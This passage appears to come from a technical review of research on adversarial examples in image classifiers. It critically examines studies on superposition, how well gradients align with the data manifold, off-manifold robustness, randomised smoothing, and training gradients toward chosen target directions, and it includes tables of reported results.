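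Removing the interference gives better evidence for this. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial example at any size they tried. Every perturbation that changed the prediction also changed the correct label. In another test, they kept one class's direction perpendicular to all the others, and attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs.

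The data influence the perturbations by affecting how the network arranges its features, since features that often occur together settle at angles that limit their interference. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random initializations arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one to another. When all the inputs were strongly correlated, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred. A perturbation can therefore reflect the statistics of the data without pointing along any class mean.

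To test the idea on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues used vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and inserted a layer with few dimensions before the final classification. For each attack from class $s$ to class $t$, they computed two numbers for every other class $c$:

- the interference $w_c\cdot(w_t-w_s)$, which depends only on the final weights
- the change in the logit of class $c$, estimated as the inner product of its gradient and the perturbation.

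They then measured the correlation between the two across classes.

| Dataset | Dimensions equal to a fifth of the classes | As many dimensions as classes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.33 |

The correlation is higher where classes must share dimensions, as the theory predicts. However, it measures how the perturbation moves the network's internal representation rather than which pixels it changes. If $J$ is the derivative of the narrow layer with respect to the image, the gradient of logit $c$ is $J^\top w_c$, so the estimated change is $w_c\cdot J\delta$. Both numbers are inner products of $w_c$ with a vector in the narrow layer, and their correlation is high when $J\delta$ points roughly along $w_t-w_s$. Many different pixel patterns could produce such a $J\delta$. The narrowest CIFAR-10 networks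 were also poor classifiers, with 58.7% accuracy compared with 89.3% for the widest.

Even without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay raised the correlation on CIFAR-10 from 0.14 to 0.79, while the number of principal components needed for 95% of the variance in the network's representation fell from 29 to 6. Stevinson and colleagues warn that regularisation could therefore make networks more vulnerable, whereas Melamed and colleagues conclude that weight decay improves robustness. Both effects could occur in the same network despite the apparent contradiction, since weight decay can shrink weights that the data do not affect while compressing the trained features into fewer dimensions. The correlation does not measure robustness, so it cannot show which effect is larger.

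*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that superposition makes adversarial perturbations look like noise, because the perturbations attack many features at once and these features have nothing in common except their interference with the target.

The toy networks compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition and made the networks more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where features settled into pairs with opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

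For ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis could vary robustness but not superposition, so they estimated superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features in a large dictionary. The activations of more robust networks were easier to rebuild with a given number of features, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. But simpler representations with fewer dimensions might also be easier to rebuild.

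In the last stage of ResNet18, clean images activated 126 features on average, PGD examples 351, and examples from the single-step fast gradient sign method only 128. The PGD count fits the idea that strong attacks use many features. However, adversarial images produce activations unlike those the autoencoder learned from, which could by itself raise the count. The experiment does not test whether the additional features make the perturbation look like noise.

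### Mixtures of many data directions

In the cluster model, the cosine similarity depends heavily on the choice of data direction. Suppose there are 100 clusters with perpendicular means, 50 in each class, and an image lies at the centre of one of them. The shortest perturbation that changes a feature-averaging network's label for the image combines all 100 means. In the robust network with one neuron per cluster, the shortest such perturbation halves the image's own cluster mean and adds half of a mean from the other class.

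| | Feature averaging | One neuron per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the perturbation | $0.10\sqrt d$ | $0.71\sqrt d$ |
| Cosine with the difference of the class means | 1 | 0.14 |
| Cosine with the difference between two cluster means | 0.14 | 1 |

If the cluster means were recognisable pictures, the robust network's perturbation would show one picture replacing another. The other network's perturbation would superimpose 100 pictures, each with 1% of the squared length, and a viewer could probably name none of them. The cosine with the difference of the class means therefore ranks the two networks in the wrong order, because the perturbation that is perfectly aligned with that difference would look like noise.

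Mixing directions has this effect only when they have little in common. An average of handwritten 3s is still legible because the strokes overlap, which also means that the images are far from perpendicular. For the same reason, the weights of Tanay and Griffin's strongly regularised SVMs could look like digits even though they were close to the difference between two averages over thousands of images.

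Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, describe another way a perturbation can align with the data and still look like noise. They model an image as a collection of patches. Each class has a robust feature, which is strong but appears in few patches (like the ears of a cat), and a non-robust feature, which is weak but appears in many. Where it appears, the non-robust feature is only about as large as the random noise.

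Li and Li's convolutional network initially learns each feature at a rate that depends on the cube of the feature's strength, summed over all patches. A feature of strength 10 in one patch contributes 1,000, while one of strength 1 in 5,000 patches contributes 5,000. Under standard training, the network therefore learns mainly the weak, widespread features. An attack can replace the correct class's weak features with those of another class, but the strong features are too large for it to erase. Li and Li prove that adversarial training strengthens how the network learns robust features and suppresses how it learns non-robust ones.

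In this model, the perturbation points along a real difference between classes, although each patch of the perturbation is indistinguishable from noise. But the model assumes that the weak features look like noise rather than deriving this from the properties of photographs.

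## Measurements on trained image classifiers

The data directions are known in linear and toy models, but for photographs researchers have to estimate them, usually with a generative model, before they can check whether adversarial training turns perturbations towards those directions.

### Distance from the image manifold

Kim and colleagues estimated the manifold with a VAE-GAN, an autoencoder trained alongside a second network that tries to tell its output from real images. Its latent space had 10 dimensions for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 128 for CIFAR-10. If $\pi(x)$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the image $x$, the distance from the manifold is

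$$d_\pi(x)=\|x-\pi(x)\|_2.$$

They trained small convolutional networks, some normally and others against $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks of three strengths each, then attacked all of them with $\ell_2$ PGD. On all three datasets, the adversarial examples of the adversarially trained networks lay closer to the manifold than those of the normally trained network, and stronger attacks during training brought them closer still. They took this as evidence that adversarial training confines the loss gradient to the manifold.

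The measurement is less direct than that claim suggests. The attacks could perturb images by an $\ell_2$ distance of up to 12, with pixel values from −1 to 1. This limit is 3 times the largest $\ell_2$ limit used in training for the digits and clothing, and 7.5 times the largest for CIFAR-10. Kim and colleagues treated the difference between the original and attacked images as the loss gradient, but the gradient can change considerably over 40 steps of PGD. The result therefore describes where large perturbations end up.

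They also compared the distances only with those of unperturbed test images, not with those of randomly perturbed ones. If the manifold is approximated as flat, a random perturbation of length 12 would have an off-manifold component of length 11.9 for the digits and 11.7 for CIFAR-10. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the standard networks' perturbations were related to the manifold. And because autoencoders favour smooth patterns, a smoother perturbation could get a smaller distance even if it were unrelated to any class.

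Kim and colleagues explain their result with Tanay and Griffin's boundary tilting. A robust network needs a boundary that is far from both classes, so adversarial training should remove the boundary's tilt along low-variance directions. The gradient, which is perpendicular to the boundary, would then point from one class toward the other. They tested this on two elongated clouds of points in the plane. Standard training produced a tilted boundary, and adversarial training reduced the tilt, more so with a stronger attack. For image networks, they offer the explanation as a conjecture.

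They were also wary of judging gradients by appearance, because some visualisation methods produce sharp pictures that have little to do with the network's decision. In a second experiment, they replaced the CIFAR-10 pixels that a gradient ranked highest with a constant value, trained a new network on the altered images and measured the drop in accuracy, which should be large if the ranking is good. In the reverse test, they removed the lowest-ranked pixels, which should lower accuracy only a little.

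Gradients from networks trained against stronger attacks mostly did better on both tests, except for the plain gradient of $\ell_2$-trained networks in the reverse test. But the networks with better gradients were less accurate on clean images. Since a new network does the classifying, these tests show that the highlighted pixels carry class information, but not necessarily that the original network used them.

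### The share of the gradient in the tangent space

In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt and colleagues measured the direction of the gradient itself. Their cleanest case used generated 32×32-pixel digits that lie on an exactly known 10-dimensional manifold. The classifier was a small convolutional network with more than 99% accuracy. For adversarial training, they randomly chose an $\ell_2$ limit of 1, 4 or 8 on the perturbation at each step.

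| Gradient | Mean share of length in the tangent space | Approximate off-manifold fraction of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Standard network | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Adversarially trained network | 0.68 | 0.54 |

The share of the gradient's squared length that lies on the manifold is well above chance for both networks, and adversarial training more than doubles it. About half of the squared length of the adversarially trained network's gradient is still off the manifold.

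The standard networks' gradients also exceeded chance on the other five datasets, which included CIFAR-10, chest X-rays and retinal photographs. The margin on CIFAR-10 was small, with an average share of 0.27 for a sample of 15 images, compared with a chance level of 0.22. Adversarial training raised the share on all four datasets where Bordt and colleagues tried it.

When they enlarged the digits to 256 by 256 pixels, the chance level fell to 0.012 and the measured shares fell too. They suspect that alignment gets harder as the manifold occupies a smaller part of the input space. But they also switched from the small network to a ResNet18, which may also have lowered the shares.

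The share also changes during training. At the start, the digit network's gradients were aligned no better than chance. Alignment rose quickly in the first steps and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented the decline.

In another run, a network trained on digits with random labels still picked up some of the structure of the manifold. This fits the calculation for two-layer networks, in which every update to the first layer is a weighted sum of training images, whatever their labels. A gradient can therefore align with the tangent space without containing information about real classes.

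Alignment can also increase without any change to the network. Multiplying the gradient by the image, pixel by pixel, raised the mean share for the digits from 0.31 to 0.40. Part of this gain may have little to do with the classifier, because the multiplication removes the gradient from the black background, where digits hardly vary. Two other methods, which average gradients over noisy or faded copies of the image, also gave higher shares than the plain gradient on all six datasets.

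### Perfect accuracy without alignment

Bordt and colleagues prove that good generalisation does not guarantee aligned gradients. Their counterexample is a one-dimensional manifold, a closed curve made of straight edges with slightly rounded corners. Half of its length is parallel to the first coordinate axis and half is perpendicular to it. The sign of the first coordinate determines the label, and there are no data in a small gap around zero in that coordinate.

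A two-layer ReLU network with the largest possible margin classifies every point correctly, and its gradient points along the first axis everywhere on the data. The share of the gradient that lies in the tangent space is therefore 1 on the edges parallel to that axis and 0 on the perpendicular edges. This shows that a classifier with no test error can have gradients that are perfectly aligned on half of the data and perfectly misaligned on the other half.

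This classifier isn't especially fragile. Most of the perpendicular edges have length 1 and lie half a unit from the boundary. On these edges, the shortest perturbation changes the one coordinate that determines the label, but it is entirely off the manifold because no small natural change moves the point closer to the other class. The tangent space contains the natural changes at a point, which need not include the change that would alter the class.

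Bordt and colleagues also point out that alignment is not sufficient for a good explanation. A random vector from the tangent space is perfectly aligned, but it has no connection to the classifier and would stay the same if someone randomized all the network's weights. If an image contains an irrelevant second object, the tangent space also includes changes to that object. They conclude that an explanation has to depend on the network as well as follow the data, and treat alignment only as a necessary condition.

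### Off-manifold robustness

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju restate alignment as a kind of robustness. Let $u$ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel value, $P$ the projection onto the tangent space and $P^\perp$ the projection onto everything perpendicular to it. A model $f$ is off-manifold robust to degree $\rho$ if

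$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+P^\perp u)-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\le\rho.$$

The ratio is small if the off-manifold part of the noise contributes little to the total change in the output. To see what this implies for the gradient $g=\nabla f(x)$, take very small noise:

1. The output changes by about $g\cdot u$.
2. Since the noise is equally strong in all directions, the average of $(g\cdot u)^2$ is $\sigma^2\|g\|_2^2$.
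3. For the off-manifold part, $g\cdot P^\perp u=(P^\perp g)\cdot u$, so the average square is $\sigma^2\|P^\perp g\|_2^2$.
4. The ratio is therefore $\|P^\perp g\|_2^2/\|g\|_2^2$.

This is exactly the off-manifold fraction of the gradient. A model barely responds to small off-manifold noise if and only if its gradient lies close to the tangent space. For small noise, the two are the same property, so neither can cause the other. With larger noise, the curvature of the manifold matters and the equality can fail.

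In the robust digit network, off-manifold noise still accounts for about 54% of the average squared change in the output, but the noise has 1,014 off-manifold dimensions and only 10 on-manifold ones. Per dimension, the robust network is about 87 times as sensitive to on-manifold noise as to off-manifold noise, compared with about 11 times for the standard network.

### The link to an optimal classifier

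The equality does not explain why a gradient on the manifold should look like anything recognizable. To explain this, Srinivas and colleagues use the Bayes-optimal classifier, which is based on the true probability density of every class. If all real images lie on the manifold, these densities are undefined elsewhere, so the researchers first blur the distribution with a little noise.

If the $C$ classes are equally common, the optimal classifier is

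$$p(i\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid i)}{\sum_j p(x\mid j)}.$$

The optimal classifier's gradient is a combination of the gradients of the class densities, which follow the data manifold. Some of these directions cancel. Suppose that an image consists of an object, whose density $s(x\mid i)$ depends on the class, and an independent background, whose density $b(x)$ does not. Then $p(x\mid i)=s(x\mid i)\,b(x)$ and the factor $b(x)$ cancels, so the optimal classifier does not depend on the background and its gradient there is zero.

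Srinivas and colleagues call the object in an image the signal and the background the distractor. They define the signal using the smallest set of pixels that leaves the rest of the image independent of the class. Under this definition, they prove that the gradient of the optimal classifier follows the signal manifold, which can be much smaller than the data manifold. The proof does not cover other classifiers. They also hypothesize that gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they lie on the signal manifold.

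Some datasets have no distractor. In MNIST, the whole digit matters and the background is empty. In a large collection of varied photographs, backgrounds usually correlate with classes, so the whole image can be signal. Srinivas and colleagues accept that in such cases even an optimal classifier's gradient would not single out an object.

To test the idea on images where the signal is known, one experiment added the letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distractor and applied noise to either the digit or the letter. A standard ResNet18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this relative difference was much larger in an adversarially trained ResNet18.

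Why would ordinary robust training, which treats all directions alike, favour the manifold? Srinivas and colleagues give an argument for training with a penalty on the gradient, which splits into two parts:

$$\lambda\|g\|_2^2=\lambda\|Pg\|_2^2+\lambda\|P^\perp g\|_2^2.$$

To tell the classes apart, the network has to respond to changes along the manifold, so shrinking the part of the gradient that lies along it eventually lowers accuracy. Shrinking the part that points off the manifold does not, because the training images never vary in those directions. In a linear model with weight decay, the weights end up entirely in the span of the training images. In a deep network, the same weights affect both parts of the gradient, so the argument is only suggestive, and Srinivas and colleagues say that a rigorous explanation is still missing.

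### Three regimes of robustness

The prediction was tested on ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 with various methods, including gradient penalties, added noise and $\ell_2$ adversarial training. For each method, the strength was varied over a wide range and networks were trained from 10 random initializations. An autoencoder provided an estimate of the tangent space, and a diffusion model's score served as a stand-in for the optimal classifier's gradient. The results fall into three regimes of increasing robustness.

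| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity on the manifold | Accuracy | Similarity of the gradient to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | high but falling | roughly constant | high | low but rising |
| Bayes-aligned | lower than on the manifold | roughly constant | high | highest |
| Excessive | low | falling | falls steeply | falling |

In the third regime, the network is insensitive even to natural changes that distinguish the classes. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that a network should not be more robust than the optimal classifier, and criticise benchmarks that reward robustness equally in all directions.

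On full-size ImageNet, the gradients of existing robust networks became more similar to the score as robustness increased. Excessively robust networks trained on a 64 by 64 pixel version showed the same decline as on CIFAR-10.

The first regime is puzzling given the earlier measurements. The weakly robust networks responded more to off-manifold perturbations than to on-manifold ones. If both kinds had the same length, as the description of the experiment suggests, this would put the alignment between the networks' gradients and the manifold below chance, since a randomly oriented gradient would give equal responses to both. Bordt and colleagues had found that the alignment of standard CIFAR-10 gradients was slightly above chance. The later experiment used a different network, changes too large for the gradient to capture, and output probabilities instead of a single logit. Any of these could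 explain the difference.

The decline in the third regime is also hard to attribute to the tangent space. The share of the gradient in the tangent space depends only on the ratio of the two sensitivities, so if both fall together, the share can stay the same while the gradient becomes less similar to the score. An excessively robust network might, for instance, respond to brightness or overall colour, which vary naturally but distinguish few classes. Its gradient would then have a high tangent share but form an uninformative image.

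### Images that a network finds convincing

Salvatore and colleagues tested more networks and found much weaker alignment. They used 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The classifiers' accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 8/255 ranges from 0% to above 70%. For every class, they sampled each network's perceptual manifold (the images it assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence) by searching from uniform random noise. The dimension of these samples shows how varied the images are that a network classifies with this much confidence.

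| Images of one class | Dimension by participation ratio | Dimension by nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | about 10 | 20 to 24 |
| Samples from the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |
| Samples from a standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |

The value for the standard network depends heavily on how the search begins. In the least robust networks, the search ends close to where it started, so the samples are still nearly the original uniform noise. A million images of that noise alone would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. This shows that random noise lies very close to every class region, which matters for vulnerability, but it gives little information about the directions that the network associates with a class.

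A test with CLIP, a network that matches images with text, supports the same conclusion. The participation ratio was above 135,000, out of 150,528 pixel values, both for sensible captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of meaningless letters.

Salvatore and colleagues compared the leading principal components of the samples with the same number of leading components from real images. The average cosine was at chance level for the standard networks and only slightly above it for the most robust ones. Adding more of the samples' components raised the cosine at nearly the rate expected of random directions, so natural patterns were scattered over thousands of the components rather than concentrated in the first few.

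A chance-level result is almost inevitable for a standard network, because its samples vary about equally in all directions and the order of their principal components is therefore nearly arbitrary. The result is more informative for robust networks, whose samples vary more in certain directions. Those directions mostly differ from the ones in which real photographs vary.

Salvatore and colleagues recognised a horse, a dog and a deer in samples from a network with 71% robust accuracy, though no independent viewers judged the samples. The participation ratios for these classes are 140, 133 and 80, among the lowest of all. They also recognised a dog and a horse from a network with 60% robust accuracy, at ratios of 307 and 289. A network with 43% robust accuracy gave only noise-like samples, with ratios from 1,397 to 3,016. On ImageNet, samples from the most robust networks showed textures and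 parts of objects.

Samples can be recognisable even when their alignment is near chance, for at least two reasons. First, principal components describe how the samples differ from their average, so an outline shared by every deer sample would be part of the average and would not affect the alignment. Second, a cosine depends on exact position, so a convincing leg or ear in an unusual place may match no component of the real images.

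These samples are also quite unlike ordinary adversarial perturbations. They start from noise instead of a photograph, and in the networks with the lowest dimensions the search moves an image by an $\ell_2$ distance of about 24. On CIFAR-10, the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 allows an $\ell_2$ distance of at most 1.74. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from real photographs, but only to check the distances, which were slightly shorter than those from noise and closely correlated with them. These results don't establish whether a small perturbation of a photograph would show the same deer.

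Across the networks, higher robust accuracy went with lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues argue from a geometric model that high dimension causes the vulnerability. They replace the class region with a randomly placed $d$-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of $D$ dimensions. If the ellipsoid is wide enough, its mean squared distance from a random image is about

$$\frac{D-d}{6}.$$

For CIFAR-10, this gives a distance of 2 for $d=3{,}060$, 470 for $d=250$ and 510 for $d=10$. The model therefore accounts for the difference between standard and robust networks, but reducing the dimension from 250 to that of real images would hardly increase the distance. The model also cannot explain why low-dimensional regions should contain recognisable pictures, since the ellipsoid has a random orientation.

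### Many perturbations for one image

Most measurements use one gradient or one perturbation per image, but Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for up to 50 perturbations per image in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They compared standard and adversarially trained ResNets on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, 10 from each class. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then repeated the search, requiring each new perturbation to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

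The perturbations grew only slowly in length. Paiton and colleagues also tried random combinations of them and found that the boundary was usually not much farther away in the combined directions than in the original ones. An image therefore has a subspace of short perturbations. The perturbations became noticeable from about the 20th direction in the robust network, but only after the 50th in the standard network.

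Paiton and colleagues did not compare these perturbations with data directions, but their being perpendicular already limits the alignment. For any single data direction $v$ and perpendicular perturbations $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_{50}$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{50}\cos^2(\delta_i,v)\le1.$$

The squared cosines between 50 perpendicular perturbations and a single data direction add up to at most 1, so their root-mean-square cosine can be at most $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14. For a tangent space of $k$ dimensions, the fractions of each perturbation's squared length that lie in the space add up to at most $k$. With $k=20$, the nearest-neighbour estimate for one CIFAR-10 class, an average of at least 60% of each perturbation's squared length must lie off the manifold. These limits hold for every network, however robust. They apply to the average over the set, so a single perturbation can still be perfectly aligned,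 though most of the 50 cannot.

The perturbations also show which classes surround an image. For each original class, Paiton and colleagues counted the labels that the 50 perturbations produced and computed the entropy of the counts, which is higher when the labels are more evenly mixed. Adversarial training raised the average entropy over all ten classes from 1.52 to 1.70. Entropy rose for eight classes, including deer (1.41 to 1.98) and cats (1.56 to 1.97), and fell for birds (1.72 to 1.59) and ships (1.74 to 1.39).

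They interpret the change as a weaker match between the network's arrangement of images and similarity in meaning. If a network organised images by meaning, one might expect a cat to be surrounded mostly by dogs and other similar animals. After adversarial training, less similar classes become more common around it. This is some evidence against the idea that robust networks simply organise images as people do.

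The entropy result doesn't contradict the alignment hypothesis, however. Entropy depends only on the labels at the boundary, so a perturbation from a cat to a truck counts the same whether it looks like a convincing wheel or static. The counts also give the 50th perturbation as much weight as the first, so the shortest few could still lead to similar classes even if the full set does not. With 10 images per class, one or two unusual images can noticeably shift the result.

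Paiton and colleagues also measured the curvature of the decision boundary and found that adversarial training flattens it, especially near the images. The gradient approximates the shortest perturbation better when the boundary is flatter. If a gradient measurement differs greatly between standard and robust networks, part of that difference may arise because the gradient approximates the standard network's perturbations less accurately.

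### Why comparing networks does not isolate alignment

Besides the alignment of gradients, adversarial training affects the curvature of the boundary, accuracy on clean images, the sparsity of the gradient (after $\ell_\infty$ training) and spatial frequency. Salvatore and colleagues found that samples from standard networks had about equal power at all frequencies, like white noise. In more robust networks, the power fell off towards high frequencies, though less steeply than in natural images.

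Even if viewers respond only to the coarser patterns, alignment will correlate with recognisability, because both increase with the strength of training. Comparing more networks across the same range of robustness would only confirm that correlation.

Comparisons within one network avoid this problem, since training is the same for every image, but their results have been less consistent. Etmann and colleagues found that alignment and robustness rose together across their ImageNet networks but were uncorrelated across images within each one. Differences in coarseness can also remain within a network. For example, averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image raises their tangent share and also smooths them.

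The measures of recognisability also depend on the data directions. Srinivas and colleagues used similarity to a diffusion model's score, which is another comparison with a direction from the data, made through a second network instead of a cosine. If gradients that lie closer to the manifold also score higher on this measure, the agreement may reflect what the two measures share. To separate alignment from coarseness, a study would have to show viewers perturbations of equal length and spatial frequency that differ only in their alignment, which none of these five studies did.

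## Experiments that change alignment or robustness

Several groups have gone beyond comparing finished networks by changing either robustness or alignment directly and then looking at the other.

### Robustness through added noise

Kaur and colleagues asked whether recognisable gradients come from adversarial training in particular or from robustness in general. They made a network robust by randomised smoothing, which needs no adversarial examples. If $f(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that a base network gives for an image, the smoothed network is

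$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[f(x+u)\big],$$

the average prediction over many noisy copies of the image. A small perturbation barely changes this collection of noisy copies, so it barely changes the average. If the two most probable classes have average probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, a theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter guarantees that no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

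$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

changes the prediction, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the guaranteed length is 0.64.

Kaur and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet photographs and smoothed it with $\sigma=0.5$. They then ran targeted PGD with an $\ell_2$ limit of 40. At each step, they added random noise to 20 copies of the current image, computed the gradient of the target class's logit at each copy, and moved the image along the average gradient.

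They judged the results by eye, using randomly chosen photographs and target classes. The altered images looked much like those from an adversarially trained network. Images generated from a blurry random start also resembled the chosen class but often lacked overall coherence. One solar dish, for example, was made of several overlapping dishes. Increasing $\sigma$ makes the network more robust and less accurate. The attack tended to produce a single object when $\sigma$ was large, and it scattered features across the image when $\sigma$ was small.

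Adversarial training is therefore not necessary for recognisable gradients. But the experiment doesn't show that robustness itself produces them, because averaging over noise could cause both robustness and recognisable gradients. Suppose the network's output contains a ripple $\sin(k\,v\cdot x)$ along some unit direction $v$. Smoothing multiplies the ripple's height by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$, which is about four millionths for $k=10$ and $\sigma=0.5$. Such ripples make a network fragile and can dominate its gradient, so removing them would make the network more robust and its gradient more recognisable. Bordt and colleagues had also found that averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input increases the share of the gradient that lies in the tangent space, even when the network stays the same.

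Training on noisy images may also affect alignment. Pixel noise hides fine detail first, because photographs have little power at high spatial frequencies. A network trained on noisy images would probably rely on coarser patterns, which are easier for people to see.

The images and the guarantee also come from slightly different functions. The guarantee concerns averaged probabilities, but Kaur and colleagues generated the images using the averaged logit of the target class because this made them more convincing. A shift common to all logits could therefore affect the images but not the guarantee.

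### Training gradients to match a target

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the experiment. They trained networks on unperturbed images only, but added a term that rewards gradients for pointing in a chosen direction. For an image $x$ with label $y$, they minimised

$$L(f(x),y)+\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{C}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla f_t(x),\,g(x,t)\big)\Big],$$

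where $L$ is the usual classification loss, $f_t$ is the logit of class $t$, $g(x,t)$ is the target gradient for that class, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the alignment term. The term covers every class, not only the correct one.

Nobody knows the ideal target gradients, so they tried four substitutes:

- **One image:** the direction from $x$ to an arbitrary training image of class $t$, which stays the same for every $x$.
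- **Class mean:** the direction from $x$ to the average image of class $t$.
- **Nearest neighbour:** the direction from $x$ to the closest image in a limited sample from class $t$.
- **Score-based:** the score of class $t$ minus the score of all images together, both from a diffusion model. The difference estimates the gradient of an ideal classifier.

In terms of the denoiser introduced earlier, the score-based target is proportional to $D_t(x,\sigma)-D(x,\sigma)$. $D_t$ estimates the clean image given that it belongs to class $t$, and $D$ estimates it without the class information. With very little noise, the two estimates are almost the same, and with a lot of noise, they depend little on the original image. Ganz and colleagues therefore used an intermediate noise level. These targets concentrate on the object, while the other three contain a faint trace of the image being subtracted.

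For their main test, they trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, some of which do not use gradients. The gradient-free attacks matter because a method that changes gradients could make those gradients useless to an attacker without making the network robust, which is called gradient masking. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the $\lambda$ they chose for each target.

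| Training | $\lambda$ | Clean images | $\ell_2$ attack, limit 0.5 | $\ell_\infty$ attack, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 93.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One image | 0.2 | 79.5 | 46.6 | 13.5 |
| Class mean | 0.2 | 81.4 | 47.3 | 11.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.2 | 80.7 | 42.1 | 7.5 |
| Score-based | 1.5 | 78.6 | 55.4 | 24.0 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | – | 86.8 | 60.8 | 19.6 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | – | 82.5 | 56.6 | 37.6 |

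All four targets gave substantial robustness to $\ell_2$ attacks but lowered clean accuracy by 12 to 15 percentage points. The gains against $\ell_\infty$ attacks were smaller. Ganz and colleagues suggest this is because the cosine is a Euclidean measure.

The results varied with the architecture and the amount of data. In a vision transformer trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the class-mean target gave 13.7% accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack and the score-based target gave 61.0%, compared with 43.0% for $\ell_2$ adversarial training. On STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images, the class-mean target reached 58.9% and the score-based target 66.0%, compared with 46.0% for $\ell_2$ adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the score-based target reached 29.3%, slightly below the 30.5% from adversarial training.

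Adding the alignment term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that already produces robust networks, also raised accuracy from 43.5% to 45.8% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack and from 57.4% to 62.7% under the $\ell_2$ attack.

In a toy example of how alignment could help, Ganz and colleagues placed clusters of two classes alternately along a straight line in the plane. A standard network classified all test points correctly, but its boundary ran close to the line, and a PGD attack with a limit of 15 reduced its accuracy to zero. Neighbouring clusters are about 45 apart, so the attack was too small to move a point into a cluster of the other class. The nearest-neighbour target pointed along the line, which made the boundary cross the line instead of following it, and accuracy under the attack rose to 75.5%.

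### Do better targets give more robustness?

Ganz and colleagues conclude that better alignment means more robustness. When they raised $\lambda$ with the score-based target, attacks produced images that looked more like the target class, and robustness rose too. They judged alignment by looking at these images, because they consider it a qualitative trait with no existing measure. The experiment shows that a stronger penalty increases both alignment and robustness, but not that one causes the other.

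The score-based target also did better than the other three, but its weight $\lambda$ was 7.5 times as large as theirs for ResNet-18 and 30 times as large for the vision transformer. Because each target used its best $\lambda$, the comparison is fair between complete methods, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the quality of the target.

The diffusion model also differs in that it learns from noisy images. Its target is therefore the gradient of an ideal classifier for noisy images, whose probabilities change more gradually than those for clean ones. Ganz and colleagues reject gradients from adversarially trained networks as targets because any resulting robustness could come from those networks. A weaker version of this objection applies to their diffusion model, but not to the class-mean and one-image targets.

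Those simpler targets have a different weakness, because a network could satisfy much of the alignment term without becoming more robust. Each target has the form $r_t-x$, where $r_t$ is an image or mean of class $t$, so $-x$ is the same for all classes. Adding $-\tfrac c2\|x\|_2^2$ to every logit adds $-cx$ to every gradient without changing any prediction. If $x$ and $r_t$ are orthogonal centred images of equal length, the cosine between $-x$ and $r_t-x$ is already 0.71.

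The trained networks became more robust, so their decisions must have changed in some way. Surprisingly, training the logit gradient to point towards one arbitrary photograph worked about as well as training it to point towards the mean of thousands. If the gradient pointed exactly towards $r_t$ everywhere, the logit could depend only on the distance to $r_t$. With the one-image target, the network would then classify images by comparing their distances to ten arbitrary photographs, which would work poorly. The benefit presumably comes from approximate alignment instead. Training with the representatives of the classes swapped, or with one smooth pattern for all classes, would show whether the class information in the target matters.

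### Smaller gradients as a common cause

The alignment term might work by making gradients smaller. Ganz and colleagues argue that their method differs from penalising gradient length because cosine similarity does not depend on length. But they do not report the gradient lengths of their trained networks, and training on such an objective can still change those lengths.

In fact, the two are hard to separate. Let the gradient be $g=a\,v+n$, where $v$ is a unit data direction and $n$ is perpendicular to it. Then

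$$\|g\|_2=\frac{a}{\cos(g,v)}.$$

Suppose the network needs a certain response $a$ along $v$ to tell the classes apart. Raising the cosine from 0.1 to 0.5 at the same $a$ then makes the gradient five times shorter. If $g$ is the gradient of the difference between two logits, the estimated distance to the boundary grows fivefold. Shortening the gradient at the same $a$ also raises the cosine. The gradient's length and its cosine with $v$ can vary independently only if $a$ can change too.

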